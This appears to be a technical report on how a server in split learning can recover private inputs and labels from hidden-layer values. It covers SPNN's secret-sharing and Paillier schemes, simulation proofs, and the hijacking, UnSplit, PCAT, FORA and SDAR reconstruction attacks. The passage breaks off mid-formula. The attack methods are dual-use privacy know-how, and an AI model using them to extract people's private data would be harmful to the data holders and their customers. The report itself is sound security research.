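# What an honest-but-curious server learns from the hidden layers of a split neural network

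## Split networks and the server that follows the rules

Split learning trains one neural network on records held by several organisations, without any of them handing its records over. Each organisation computes the first layer or layers on its own machines and sends only the result to a more powerful computer, usually owned by someone else, which computes the rest. The method dates from 2018, and its inventors had health care and finance in mind.

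*Towards Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Network via Algorithmic-Cryptographic Co-design* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of two companies that want to detect fraudulent customers. If one company knows what people buy, the other knows how they pay, and many people are customers of both, a model that uses both sets of data should do better than a model that uses only one. But data protection law keeps the companies from merging their tables. Their data is vertically partitioned, which means that the parties have different features (columns) of the same records (rows). In a horizontal partition, the parties have the same columns for different people, such as hospitals that keep similar files on different patients.

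Before any training, the companies must find the customers they have in common and put them in the same order. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection does this. Zhou and colleagues assume this step is already done, as does most of the literature, but the assumption is larger than it looks. In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) sampled pairs of related databases from a large corpus built on Wikidata and found that only 0.2% of them matched fully and exactly. They also report that very few systems for vertically partitioned data are in real use.

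### Layers, gradients and the cut

A neural network is a chain of functions. In the simplest kind, each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, bends the sums with some simple non-linear function and passes the new list along. With *L* layers, the prediction for a record *x* is

ŷ = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …).

Computing this from the inside out is called the forward pass. A loss function then measures how far the prediction is from the label *y*, here "fraud" or "not fraud". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. This requires the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The chain rule makes it possible to calculate the gradient backwards, one layer at a time. Updating a layer requires only the gradient from the layer after it and the values from the layer before it, with no other information from the rest of the network.

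So one can cut the chain and give the pieces to different parties. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, described the procedure first. Write *f* for the layers before the cut and *g* for the layers after it. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The data holder runs a batch of records through *f* and sends the output, z = f(x), to the server together with the labels.
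2. The server computes ŷ = g(z) and the loss.
3. The server works backwards through *g*, updates its own weights, and arrives at ∂loss/∂z, the gradient with respect to the numbers it received.
4. The server sends that gradient back. The data holder multiplies it by ∂z/∂θ, where θ stands for the weights of *f*, and updates those weights.

Gupta and Raskar show that training a split network gives the same result as ordinary training on one machine, provided that the starting weights and the order of the data are the same. When several data holders have the same kind of records, they take turns training, and each fetches the latest weights of *f* from whoever trained last.

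*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) calls the last layer on the data holders' side the cut layer. Other names for its output include activations, intermediate representations, embeddings and "smashed data". This report uses "hidden values" for all of them. The word "smashed" overstates how much of the data is destroyed. For a standard image network, *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) reports an output at the cut of 4,096 numbers per picture, while the picture itself, at 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, has 3,072. The server in that case receives more numbers than the data holder started with, so if the hidden values conceal anything, it is not because there are too few of them.

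### Three ways to arrange the parties

In the plain arrangement just described, the server gets the labels, which is a problem when a label is a diagnosis or a suspicion of fraud. Gupta and Raskar also proposed a remedy, the U-shaped split, in which the data holder runs the first and last layers and the server runs only the middle ones. The server returns its output to the data holder, which finishes the computation, calculates the loss against labels that never leave its premises, and sends a gradient back for the server to continue with. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that this doubles the traffic, since hidden values and gradients are each sent between the two parties twice. They still consider it nearly indispensable for language models, because the label at each position is the next piece of the text, so a server that had the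 labels could read the text.

The server can still learn something about labels the data holder withholds, because the gradient the data holder sends depends on them. Suppose the data holder kept no final layers and computed only the loss. For a yes-or-no label and the usual loss function, the gradient at the network's final score is the predicted probability minus the label. This is negative for every fraud and positive for every honest customer, so the server could infer each label from the gradient's sign. Keeping final layers on the data holder's side makes the labels harder to infer but does not remove the signal.

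In the vertical arrangement, each data holder has its own first layers. In the example of Vepakomma and colleagues, a radiology centre runs its images through one partial network and a pathology laboratory runs its test results through another. The server joins the two outputs end to end and trains the rest of the network. In *HybridFL*, Khan, ten Thij and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for payments between banks. The sending and receiving banks each turn an account's history into a list of 64 numbers, and the payment processor combines these with 64 numbers of its own, computed from features such as the amount, currency and time. They tested it on synthetic data from the payment network SWIFT, with ten banks and 810,563 transactions. The processor has its own private features and labels, so it is both a data holder and the server. More often the server is an outsider with computing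 power but no private data, and from here on "the server" means one of this kind.

### What the server sees

Cryptographers classify untrustworthy parties by how far they will deviate from a protocol. An honest-but-curious party (also "semi-honest" or "passive") follows the protocol but tries to infer everything it can from the data it handles. A malicious party may do anything. Zhou and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious party because protocols secure against malicious ones are usually too slow to use. Most work on split learning makes the same assumption, which fits fairly well for a cloud company that has signed a contract and keeps its logs.

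An honest-but-curious server's view is everything it sees during the protocol. Cihangiroglu and colleagues list the hidden values, the gradients and the server's own weights as they change during training. In the plain arrangement, the view also includes the labels. If a record goes through training a hundred times, the server receives its hidden values a hundred times, each time computed with slightly different weights. For five data holders training on a modest collection of small pictures, Cihangiroglu and colleagues put the traffic across the cut at 152.6 gigabytes over a hundred passes, half of it hidden values and half gradients.

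Researchers disagree about whether the server also knows the architecture (the number, type and size) of the data holders' layers. Gupta and Raskar wanted the server to control the design of the network. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) first assume an architecture agreed beforehand, then drop that assumption so that the server knows only the sizes of the input and output. The cautious choice is to assume that the server knows the architecture. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) also assumes that the attacker knows which defence the data holder uses.

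Most attacks need one more thing, which does not come from the protocol at all: auxiliary data, records from elsewhere that resemble the private ones. Zhu and colleagues write the attacker in a plain split as a function of four arguments,

X̂ = A(Y, Z, θ_g, D′),

where Y is the labels, Z the hidden values, θ_g the server's weights, D′ the auxiliary data and X̂ the guess at the private features. They require that D′ contain none of the private records. Their reason for granting it is that the parties must discuss the task and the kind of data before they can choose a network, so the server knows what to collect. This is easier to accept for photographs, which anyone can download, than for the payment histories of two companies' customers.

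### What the server lacks

The server does not have the weights of *f*, and it cannot query *f* by feeding in a record of its choice and observing the output. The privacy claim depends mostly on these two limits. With the weights, the server could search for an input x* whose hidden values f(x*) are close to the ones it received. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) formulates reconstruction in general as this kind of search. With queries alone, the server could run its auxiliary records through *f* and use the resulting input-output pairs to train a second network that turns outputs back into inputs.

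A server does not need the exact weights of *f*, because a rough working substitute for *f*, or for its inverse, would be enough. Gupta and Raskar thought the first gap was very wide because of how long an exhaustive search would take. If *f* contains a dense layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, then one can reorder its *N* outputs in *N*! ways and get a network that does the same job. With 4,096 outputs and one second per ordering, a server trying them in turn would need longer than the age of the universe. The count is right, but a server has no reason to search this way. Gupta and Raskar called their argument a sketch and left a rigorous analysis aside.

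The gap also narrows when the data holders start from a public model. According to *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), adapting a pre-trained language model changes its weights so little that the server can use its own copy of the original model in place of the adapted one.

A further assumption, which Zhou and colleagues state explicitly, is that no data holder colludes with the server. This matters a great deal where data holders take turns using the same first layers, because one of them could give the server the function that all the others apply to their records. Collusion does less damage in the vertical arrangement, since each party has its own *f*, but a colluding company would still give the server its half of every shared customer's file.

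### A server that breaks the rules

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed what a server can do once it stops following the protocol. It presented the feature-space hijacking attack, which works because the data holder updates *f* with whatever gradient the server returns and has no direct way of knowing which loss that gradient comes from.

The malicious server ignores the agreed task and trains three networks on auxiliary data. A pilot network turns records into hidden values, and a decoder turns those values back into records. A discriminator learns to distinguish the pilot's hidden values from those the data holder sends. The server then returns gradients that train *f* to fool the discriminator. The data holder's hidden values gradually come to resemble the pilot's, so the decoder begins to work on them too. This took about a thousand rounds for handwritten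 digits and about three thousand for photographs of faces. The server does not need to know the architecture of *f* or the original task. A U-shaped split does not prevent the attack, because the server can send forged values to the data holder's last layers and ignore the gradient it gets in return.

Pasquini and colleagues doubted that the data holder could detect a hijacking attack, arguing in *Unleashing the Tiger* that data holders never have the whole network and so cannot test it. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect the attack. The data holder first trains a complete network alone on 1% of its data, keeps the gradients as samples of honest behaviour, and then checks whether the server's gradients fall among them. On four image collections, this caught every run of the plain hijacking attack after little more than 1% of the first pass through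 the data. False alarms ranged from none on the two simplest collections to 14% of honest runs on the hardest, and fell to zero when the data holder set aside more data for the check. The method requires the data holder to run the full network for a while, which split learning was meant to avoid, and it might fail against a server that behaves honestly at first and attacks later.

Such checks cannot detect a passive server, because it returns correct gradients and sends exactly the messages an incurious server would. It can analyse its copy of the hidden values on its own machines, perhaps months later. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, note that an active attacker has more control but a passive one is harder to detect. Data holders can therefore protect themselves from a passive server only by making the hidden values reveal less or by never sharing them.

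### What can leak, and how to measure it

"Leakage" covers several kinds of loss. In reconstruction, the server recovers the whole input exactly or nearly, such as every column of a customer's file. In property inference, it guesses a single attribute, such as whether the customer has a loan. Pasquini and colleagues consider property inference easier than reconstruction and harder to defend against, and their attack can perform it if a classifier replaces the decoder. Label inference recovers the label, which in a medical model may be the diagnosis. In membership inference, the server tries to determine whether a certain person's record was in the training set. Revealing this is harmless for a shop but serious for a clinic that treats a single disease. A system can resist one of these attacks and fail against another; for example, hidden values too coarse to reconstruct a face may still reveal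 the person's sex.

The common measure of reconstruction is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the server's guess and the truth. Suppose a record has two features, 0.2 and 0.8, and the server guesses 0.3 and 0.6. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, so the MSE is 0.025. A lower MSE generally means more leakage, but the figure depends on the scale. Pasquini and colleagues measure it on images whose values run from −1 to 1, where the same mistake counts four times as much as on a scale from 0 to 1. The MSE can also be low when the server has learned nothing. If a feature is 0 for 99 out of 100 customers and 1 for the other, a server that has received no data and always guesses 0 gets an MSE of 0.01.

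For yes-or-no attributes, many researchers use the AUC, the chance that the attacker's score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the server gives two customers with loans scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two without loans scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Accuracy is a poor substitute when one answer is rare. In the SWIFT data that Khan and colleagues used, one class outnumbers the other by 903 to 1, so an attacker who always picks the more common class is right 99.9% of the time but has an AUC of 0.5.

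## A protocol that encrypts the first layer and shows the server the result

In an ordinary vertical split, each company computes its own first layer, and the server receives two separate sets of hidden values. Zhou and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University designed SPNN ("scalable and privacy-preserving deep neural network") to reduce what the server receives. SPNN uses cryptography only for the first layer, which the two companies compute together without showing each other their records. The server then receives that layer's output unencrypted and runs the rest of the network at normal speed.

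SPNN gives the first-layer weights for each company's features to that company: θ_A to company A and θ_B to company B. The server has the weights of the middle layers. Company A, which also owns the labels, has those of the last layer, so the split is U-shaped and the server gets no labels. If X_A and X_B are the two companies' tables for a batch of customers, the first layer is

h₁ = X_A·θ_A + X_B·θ_B.

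The server receives the same numbers that one dense layer would produce from the merged table. SPNN leaves out the non-linear function that normally comes next, because the server can apply it. This gives the server slightly more information than it needs, since a common function like ReLU turns every negative number into zero, but the server receives the original negative values.

In a small example, one customer has one feature at each of two companies, and the layer has a single output. Company A has the feature value 3 and the weight 2, company B has the feature value 5 and the weight 4, and the output is 3·2 + 5·4 = 6 + 20 = 26. SPNN has two ways to give the server the 26 without sending it the 6 or the 20.

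### Version one: shares and multiplication triples

The first version uses secret sharing. To share a number, its owner picks a random number, gives that to the other party and keeps the difference. Suppose the companies calculate modulo 1000, keeping only the last three digits of any result. Company A can then split its 3 into 203 and 800, which add up to 1003. Alone, each share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, so B learns nothing from the 800. SPNN does the same modulo a power of two, and turns decimals into whole numbers by keeping 16 binary digits after the point.

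Adding two shared numbers is easy, because each party adds the shares it has. Multiplying them is harder: (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) includes products such as a₀b₁, whose factors belong to different parties. The usual solution is a multiplication triple, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. Before the calculation starts, the parties obtain shares of three numbers *u*, *v* and *w*, where *u* and *v* are random, *w* = *uv*, and neither party knows any of the three. To multiply *a* by *b*, they reveal e = a − u and f = b − v to each other, which is safe because *u* and *v* are random and secret. Then

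ab = w + e·b + f·a − e·f.

No term on the right multiplies one secret by another, so each party can calculate its part from its own shares, and one of them subtracts *ef*. For example, if a = 7, b = 6, u = 4 and v = 1, then w = 4, e = 3 and f = 5, and the formula gives 4 + 18 + 35 − 15 = 42.

For the customer above, the protocol runs as follows:

1. A splits its feature 3 into 203 and 800 and its weight 2 into 702 and 300. It sends the 800 and the 300 to B.
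2. B splits its feature 5 into 400 and 605 and its weight 4 into 100 and 904. It sends the 400 and the 100 to A.
3. A multiplies the feature shares it now has by the matching weight shares: 203·702 + 400·100 = 182,506, or 506 modulo 1000. B does the same and gets 800·300 + 605·904 = 786,920, or 920.
4. This leaves A's feature shares times B's weight shares, which come to 500 modulo 1000, and B's feature shares times A's weight shares, which come to 100. The companies calculate both with triples, so that neither sees the results. A ends up with, say, 731 and 415, and B with 769 and 685.
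5. A adds 506, 731 and 415 and gets 652. B adds 920, 769 and 685 and gets 374. Both send their totals to the server.
6. The server adds 652 and 374 and gets 1026, or 26.

Making the triples takes most of the time in such a calculation. In *SecureML*, Mohassel and Zhang (2017) trained an entire network on shares. Training a network of 266 neurons on 60,000 records took 21,000 seconds, or 653 seconds without the preparation, which is mostly making triples.

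SPNN could do without triples. Each company knows both its own features and its own weights, so A can calculate its 6 alone and B its 20, and only the addition needs protection. If the companies agree on a random number such as 137, A can send 6 + 137 = 143 and B can send 20 − 137, which is 883 modulo 1000. The server adds the two modulo 1000 and again gets 26, by a simpler method than SPNN's first version. *Secure Forward Aggregation for Vertical Federated Neural Networks* (2022) uses similar masks, and *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2023) adapts a related technique to the gradients.

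### Version two: adding under encryption

The second version of SPNN uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers without being able to read them. The server creates an encryption key, which it publishes, and a matching decryption key, which it keeps. Company A calculates its 6, encrypts it and sends the ciphertext to B. Company B encrypts its 20, combines the two ciphertexts into an encryption of 26 and sends that to the server, which decrypts it.

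Zhou and colleagues use the Paillier scheme. In its common form, the public key is a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and the ciphertext of a number *m* is

(1 + n)^m · r^n modulo n²,

where *r* is a fresh random number. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents *m*, so the product is a ciphertext of the sum. With the toy key n = 35, A's 6 becomes 123 if r = 2, and B's 20 becomes 432 if r = 3. The product of 123 and 432 is 461 modulo 1225, and the server decrypts 461 to 26. Real keys have hundreds of digits. The random *r* prevents guessing: without it, B could encrypt 1, 2, 3 and so on until it got the ciphertext that A had sent.

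The encrypted version sends much less data than the version with shares, but it spends time encrypting and decrypting. Zhou and colleagues found that the version with shares was much faster on a good connection, while the encrypted version's speed hardly depended on the network. At 100 kilobits per second, on the smaller of their two datasets, the encrypted version was faster.

### What the designers got in return

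Zhou and colleagues tested SPNN on two public datasets, dividing the features equally between two companies. One dataset has 284,807 card transactions, some of them fraudulent, with 28 features each. The other has 3,672 records of companies that may be in financial distress, with 556 features each after encoding. The researchers compared SPNN with a plain network trained on the merged data, with split learning, and with SecureML, which keeps every layer in shares. Times are in seconds per pass through the data at 100 megabits per second, and SPNN's times are for the version that uses shares.

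| | AUC, fraud | AUC, distress | Seconds, fraud | Seconds, distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.8772 | 0.9379 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Split learning | 0.8624 | 0.9032 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| SPNN | 0.8637 | 0.9314 | 37.22 | 21.84 |
| SecureML | 0.8558 | 0.9092 | 960.30 | 751.29 |

SPNN was 26 times faster than SecureML on the fraud data and 34 times faster on the distress data, but about 50 times slower than split learning on both. The distress data has only about 2,570 training records, and the batch size was 5,000, so the 21.84 seconds covered a single update of the weights. The results date from 2020 and are for very small networks, and SecureML, the fully protected alternative, dates from 2017. They explain why the designers were willing to show the server a layer, but they are a poor guide to how long full protection takes now.

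The case for better accuracy is weaker. Zhou and colleagues argue that split learning loses information because each company trains its first layer alone, whereas SPNN combines the features from the start. The distress data supports this, and they also report that split learning tends to get worse as the number of companies grows, while SPNN does not. On the fraud data, however, SPNN beats split learning by only 0.0013 and trails the plain network by 0.0135. They attribute the gap to the plain network to rounding, but Mohassel and Zhang found that the same rounding method did not reduce accuracy on two other datasets, given enough binary digits. The fraud scores also vary between papers. *Industrial Scale Privacy Preserving Deep Neural Network* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier design by much the same group, reports an AUC of 0.9270 for a plain network with the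 same layer sizes on the same data. That differs by 0.05 from the plain network's score in Zhou and colleagues' paper, so SPNN's lead of 0.0013 over split learning means very little.

### What the sum hides and what it exposes

In both versions the server gets the 26 but not the 6 or the 20, so it cannot tell how much each company contributed to the total. This improves on the ordinary vertical split. Fu, Xue and colleagues (2022) describe in *BlindFL* what the separate values can reveal. If two customers have similar features at company A, their hidden values from A will be similar too, and where a feature is a category, equal values can show that two customers belong to the same category. Adding B's values blurs these patterns but does not remove them, because two customers who are alike in both tables still get nearly the same sum.

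The server also gets the joint layer for every customer in every pass, and it can learn more by comparing passes. After each batch the server sends back *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to h₁. Each company then lowers its weight by η·g times its feature, where η is the learning rate. Suppose that η·g is 0.1 and that the customer above is the only one in the batch. A's weight falls from 2 to 1.7 and B's from 4 to 3.5, so the customer's next sum is 5.1 + 17.5 = 22.6. The server calculated *g* itself and normally knows the learning rate from the agreed set-up, so it can divide the drop of 3.4 by 0.1 to get 34, which is 3² + 5², the sum of the squared features. If it knows that both features are counts, it can work out that they are 3 and 5, but not which company has which.

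In real training, a batch has thousands of customers with many features each, so the server gets a large system of equations about how similar the customers are to one another. Any noise in the updates makes those equations less exact. But the example shows that a sum can hide each company's contribution and still reveal a lot about the customer.

### If a company helps the server

All this assumes that neither company colludes with the server. If B tells the server that its contribution was 20, the server can subtract that from 26 to get A's contribution, 6. This works in both versions of SPNN.

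In the encrypted version, B has the even simpler option of forwarding the ciphertext of A's 6 to the server, which has the key and can decrypt it without learning anything about B's own customers. A also has to protect the message to B with another layer of encryption, because otherwise the server could intercept it and read it without B's help.

Either way, the server gets A's hidden values on their own, as it would in ordinary split learning, so A loses the advantage it gained from the cryptography. The server still doesn't have A's features or weights.

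Zhou and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the server is usually a well-established company or a government, with a reputation to lose. Designs of this period often gave one outsider a similar role. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) describes a coordinator that creates the keys for the other parties, and *A Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Graph Convolutional Network* (2021) proposes a government authority or secure hardware for this role. Mohassel and Zhang define security more strictly. Any number of data holders may collude with one of the two servers, and the colluders must still learn nothing about the other data holders beyond the trained model.

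Fu and colleagues could not assume collusion away, because in BlindFL company B runs the rest of the network itself and so is a data holder and the server at once. It receives the same sum as the server in SPNN, and if it knew its own contribution, it could subtract it. BlindFL therefore keeps B from knowing its own weights. It splits A's weights into U_A + V_A and B's into U_B + V_B, and gives each company one part of each. The sum becomes

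Z = X_A·(U_A + V_A) + X_B·(U_B + V_B),

where A has U_A and V_B, and B has U_B and V_A. The companies calculate the products with V_A and V_B under encryption, because in each of them one company has the features and the other has the weights. B learns Z, but not its own contribution to it, so it has nothing to subtract. BlindFL also encrypts the gradient before A sees it. Here A is the company without labels, and Fu and colleagues found that the gradient would give away almost all of them.

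### What a security proof covers

Cryptographers usually prove that a protocol is private by simulation. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains that this method compares the real world with an ideal world that is secure by definition. In the ideal world for SPNN, the two companies would hand their features and weights to a trusted third party, which would calculate h₁, give it to the server and reveal nothing else. The real protocol is secure if the server learns no more from it than it would in the ideal world.

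The proof consists of writing a simulator, a program that receives only a party's own input and the output that the protocol prescribes for it, and produces an imitation of everything the party sees. For a calculation without randomness, like this one, the condition is

S(input, prescribed output) ≈ view.

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the simulated messages from the real ones, except with a probability that becomes negligible as the keys get longer. If such a simulator exists, the party could have produced the messages itself from its input and output, so it learns nothing more from receiving them.

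Zhou and colleagues give no formal proof for SPNN, but the part of a proof that covers the server is short. In the version with shares, the server has no input and its prescribed output is 26. The simulator picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 118, and sets the other share to 908, since 118 + 908 = 1026, which is 26 modulo 1000. A real run produces a pair such as 652 and 374. In both cases the first number is random and the second makes the total 26 modulo 1000, so no test can tell the simulated pair from a real one. In the encrypted version, the simulator encrypts 26. To imitate what B sees, it gives B an encryption of 0 in place of A's 6, and B cannot tell the difference without the key.

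The simulator was given the 26 before it produced each imitation of the server's view. The proof shows that the server learns nothing beyond h₁ and what it can work out from h₁, which counts as permitted. The 34 in the earlier example is also permitted, because the server derived it from two prescribed outputs and a gradient it already had. The same kind of proof would work if the companies had agreed to give the server their complete customer tables, since the simulator would receive the tables as the prescribed output and copy them into its imitation. How much h₁ reveals about the features depends on the data, the weights and what else the server knows, and the definition of security does not take any of these into account.

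Fu and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their proof. Their simulation theorem covers the exchange that produces Z, but not what B can conclude from Z. They therefore add a second theorem, which shows that infinitely many values of A's features, and of A's contribution to the sum, remain possible given Z and its gradient. B can't be certain of these values, but the theorem still leaves room for a very good guess. There are infinitely many numbers between 2.99 and 3.01, and an attacker who had narrowed a feature down to that range would know it for all practical purposes.

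### No guarantee for the hidden layer

SPNN has no theorem about what h₁ reveals. Zhou and colleagues expect a corrupted server to infer as much as it can from the hidden values, and they defend against this by adding noise to the gradients during training. They conclude that SPNN preserves privacy "to a large extent", since the features, the labels and the weights next to them stay with the data holders. The cryptography protects the companies from each other and hides who contributed what, but it does not protect the customers from a server that can work out their features from the sum.

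The SPNN paper itself gives reasons to doubt that hidden values are safe to show a server. It criticises ordinary split learning because hidden values may reveal properties of a record or whether it was in the training set. In its own test, an attacker inferred transaction amounts from SPNN's hidden values, though less reliably when training included noise. Some newer designs do not show the hidden values to any server. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), the data holders split their hidden values into shares for several servers, which continue the computation on the shares.

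Zheng and colleagues had already tried to recover inputs from the first layer. They gave the server some private images of handwritten digits with the matching hidden values, and trained a network on these pairs to turn hidden values back into images. The network then recovered digits the server had never seen. As a defence, they trained the first layer to resist a simulated attacker of this kind. This made the recovered digits harder to recognise, but Zheng and colleagues concede that one can still make a good guess at them. They argue that a server would hardly ever get private inputs in practice. That objection is fair, since an honest-but-curious server receives the hidden values without the inputs. To repeat the attack, it would need auxiliary data good enough to make up for the missing pairs.

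## Experiments that reconstruct images from hidden values

Since 2022, researchers have found several ways for an honest-but-curious server to reconstruct images without matching pairs of inputs and hidden values. In each, the server builds a stand-in that imitates the data holder's layers *f*, and learns to reverse the stand-in. The attacks differ mainly in what the server must know or own before it can build a good stand-in.

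### Knowing only the architecture

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, assume a server that knows the type and size of the data holder's layers but has no auxiliary data at all. The server starts with random weights θ̃ for its stand-in f̃ and a first guess x̃ at the picture. It then alternates between two steps, where z stands for the hidden values it received:

x̃ ← the picture that minimises MSE(f̃(x̃), z) + λ·TV(x̃)

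θ̃ ← the weights that minimise MSE(f̃(x̃), z)

TV is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It steers the search towards smooth pictures and away from random speckle. Erdoğan and colleagues also tried changing the picture and the weights at the same time, but this often worked less well.

The test images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, deer and frogs. Recovering one image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer. With one layer on the data holder's side, the mean squared error between the original and recovered images was 0.051. It rose to 0.111 with five layers and fell to 0.089 with six.

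Zhu and colleagues later ran UnSplit against a standard network with 9 to 15 layers on the data holder's side and got no recognisable pictures at any cut. They point out that different inputs can produce matching outputs. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a single weight, and the server receives 6. The input could be 3 and the weight 2, or the reverse, and the server's data fits both equally well. UnSplit can choose between such pairs only by favouring smoother pictures.

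The mean squared errors in this test ranged from 0.066 to 0.068, about what a server would get without learning anything about the pictures. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so guessing the same average colour for every picture would give an error of about 0.06. The attack was also slow. At the deepest cut, one batch of 128 pictures took almost two hours on half of a powerful graphics processor. Attacking all 20,000 batches of the training run would have taken more than four years, so Zhu and colleagues attacked only the last one.

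### A few labelled pictures and the server's own weights

The pseudo-client attack (PCAT) of Gao and Zhang (2023) assumes that the server knows only the input and output format of the data holder's layers, but has a small set of labelled pictures for the same task, about 0.1% to 5% as many as the data holder has. The server uses these pictures to train a stand-in for the data holder's layers, without using the private hidden values.

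The server runs an auxiliary picture through the stand-in and feeds the result into *g*, the layers it trains with the data holder. It compares *g*'s prediction with the picture's label and updates the stand-in to reduce the error. It does not update *g* in this step, because the protocol allows the server to train *g* only on the data holder's batches.

This works because *g* trained together with *f* and can use only hidden values arranged the way *f* arranges them. Suppose *f* outputs the brightness of a patch first and its redness second. *g* then uses the first number as brightness. A stand-in that outputs the two in the opposite order will cause wrong predictions, and the gradient from *g* will push it towards the right order. The server therefore does not have to try Gupta and Raskar's astronomical number of orderings one by one.

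Gao and Zhang measured how well a stand-in joined to *g* could classify handwritten digits when the server had only ten auxiliary pictures, one of each digit. A network trained on those ten pictures alone was right 51.33% of the time. A stand-in trained with the finished *g* reached 83.05%, and one trained alongside *g* from the start reached 90.7%. They attribute the last gain to the successive versions of *g*, which lead the stand-in along much the same path as *f*. The attack improved further when the server skipped the first hundred batches, during which *g* is still erratic, and when it chose auxiliary pictures with the same labels as the private ones.

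Once the stand-in is ready, the server runs its auxiliary pictures through it to make the pairs it was missing, then trains a decoder to turn the outputs back into pictures. It applies the decoder to the private hidden values and adjusts each resulting picture until the stand-in's output for it is close to the hidden values received. This last step resembles UnSplit, but the weights stay fixed and the search starts from the decoder's picture. The server could reconstruct private 3s even when its auxiliary pictures included no 3s and only five examples of every other digit.

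Those five examples came from the private training set, as did the auxiliary pictures in many of the other tests. A server in a real system should have none of the private records, and Gao and Zhang's results suggest that this matters. When they replaced the private pictures with others from the same collection, then with pictures from a different one, the stand-in classified less accurately each time.

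### Public pictures without labels

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) presents FORA (feature-oriented reconstruction attack), which needs no private pictures, no labels and no knowledge of the architecture. It does not use the server's weights either, so a U-shaped split does not affect it. The server trains a stand-in for the data holder's layers on public pictures of the same general kind as the private ones, so that the stand-in's outputs are statistically similar to the hidden values the data holder sends.

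The server trains the stand-in using two measures of similarity. The first comes from a discriminator like the one in the hijacking attack, but here the stand-in learns to fool it and the server does not tamper with *f*. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares many averages over two sets of values, since sets that match on one average can differ on another. For example, {1, 3} and {2, 2} both have an average of 2, but the averages of their squares are 5 and 4. When training ends, the server trains a decoder on its public pictures and applies it to hidden values it saved from the final stage.

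The researchers tested FORA on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 private pictures. The server had 5,000 pictures from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, and the researchers removed every picture that appears in both datasets. They scored the results by structural similarity, which compares the patterns in two pictures and is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. They also tested PCAT for comparison and gave it 5% of the private pictures.

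| Cut point | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 |
| 4 (deepest) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 |

FORA did better than PCAT at the first three cuts without access to any private images. At the fourth cut, all three attacks failed by this measure.

FORA also needs little auxiliary data. With 1,000 public pictures, 2% of the size of the private set, the results at the second cut were only slightly worse. Removing all animals from the auxiliary set lowered the similarity at that cut from 0.830 to 0.768, and removing vehicles and other lifeless objects instead lowered it to 0.732. A server can thus learn to reconstruct a truck from pictures of birds and cats, because it needs to learn how *f* transforms edges and colours, which occur in pictures of both trucks and animals.

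Faces were harder to reconstruct. The data holder had 162,770 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, and the server had 10,000 faces from another collection, FFHQ. At the second cut, the similarity was 0.476. It rose to 0.777 when the server's faces also came from CelebA, whereas the same change on CIFAR-10 raised it only from 0.830 to 0.832. The researchers suggest that the two face collections differ in how people selected and aligned the photographs. If so, even a large public collection of the same subject may not substitute well for the private one.

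### SDAR and its four losses

Zhu and colleagues guide their attack with both the server's weights, as in PCAT, and the private hidden values, as in FORA. They call it SDAR, short for simulator decoding with adversarial regularization. It assumes the server has labelled auxiliary pictures from the same classes as the private ones. They first tried a version without discriminators, which is close to PCAT. Its decoder worked almost perfectly on the auxiliary pictures but failed on the private ones, because the stand-in had adapted too closely to the auxiliary set.

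SDAR therefore adds two discriminators, *d₁* for hidden values and *d₂* for pictures. Each outputs the probability *p* that its input is genuine. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes errors in this probability. The penalty is BCE(p, 1) = −log p if the correct answer is "genuine" and BCE(p, 0) = −log(1 − p) if it is "imitation". X′ and Y′ denote the auxiliary pictures and labels, Z the private hidden values, and *r* the decoder. After each batch, the server updates four networks, each with its own loss.

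The stand-in f̃ minimises

ℓ(g(f̃(X′)), Y′) + λ₁·BCE(d₁(f̃(X′)), 1).

The first term is the ordinary training loss ℓ on the auxiliary pictures, with *g* held fixed, as in PCAT. The second term is a penalty that grows as *d₁* gives the stand-in's outputs a lower probability of being genuine. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and rises to 1.61 at 0.2. It is weighted by λ₁ = 0.02, so it acts as a small correction to the first term.

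The discriminator *d₁* minimises

BCE(d₁(f̃(X′)), 0) + BCE(d₁(Z), 1).

This trains *d₁* to give low probabilities to the stand-in's outputs and high ones to the hidden values that the data holder sends. As *d₁* improves, the stand-in has to produce outputs more like the real hidden values.

The decoder *r* minimises

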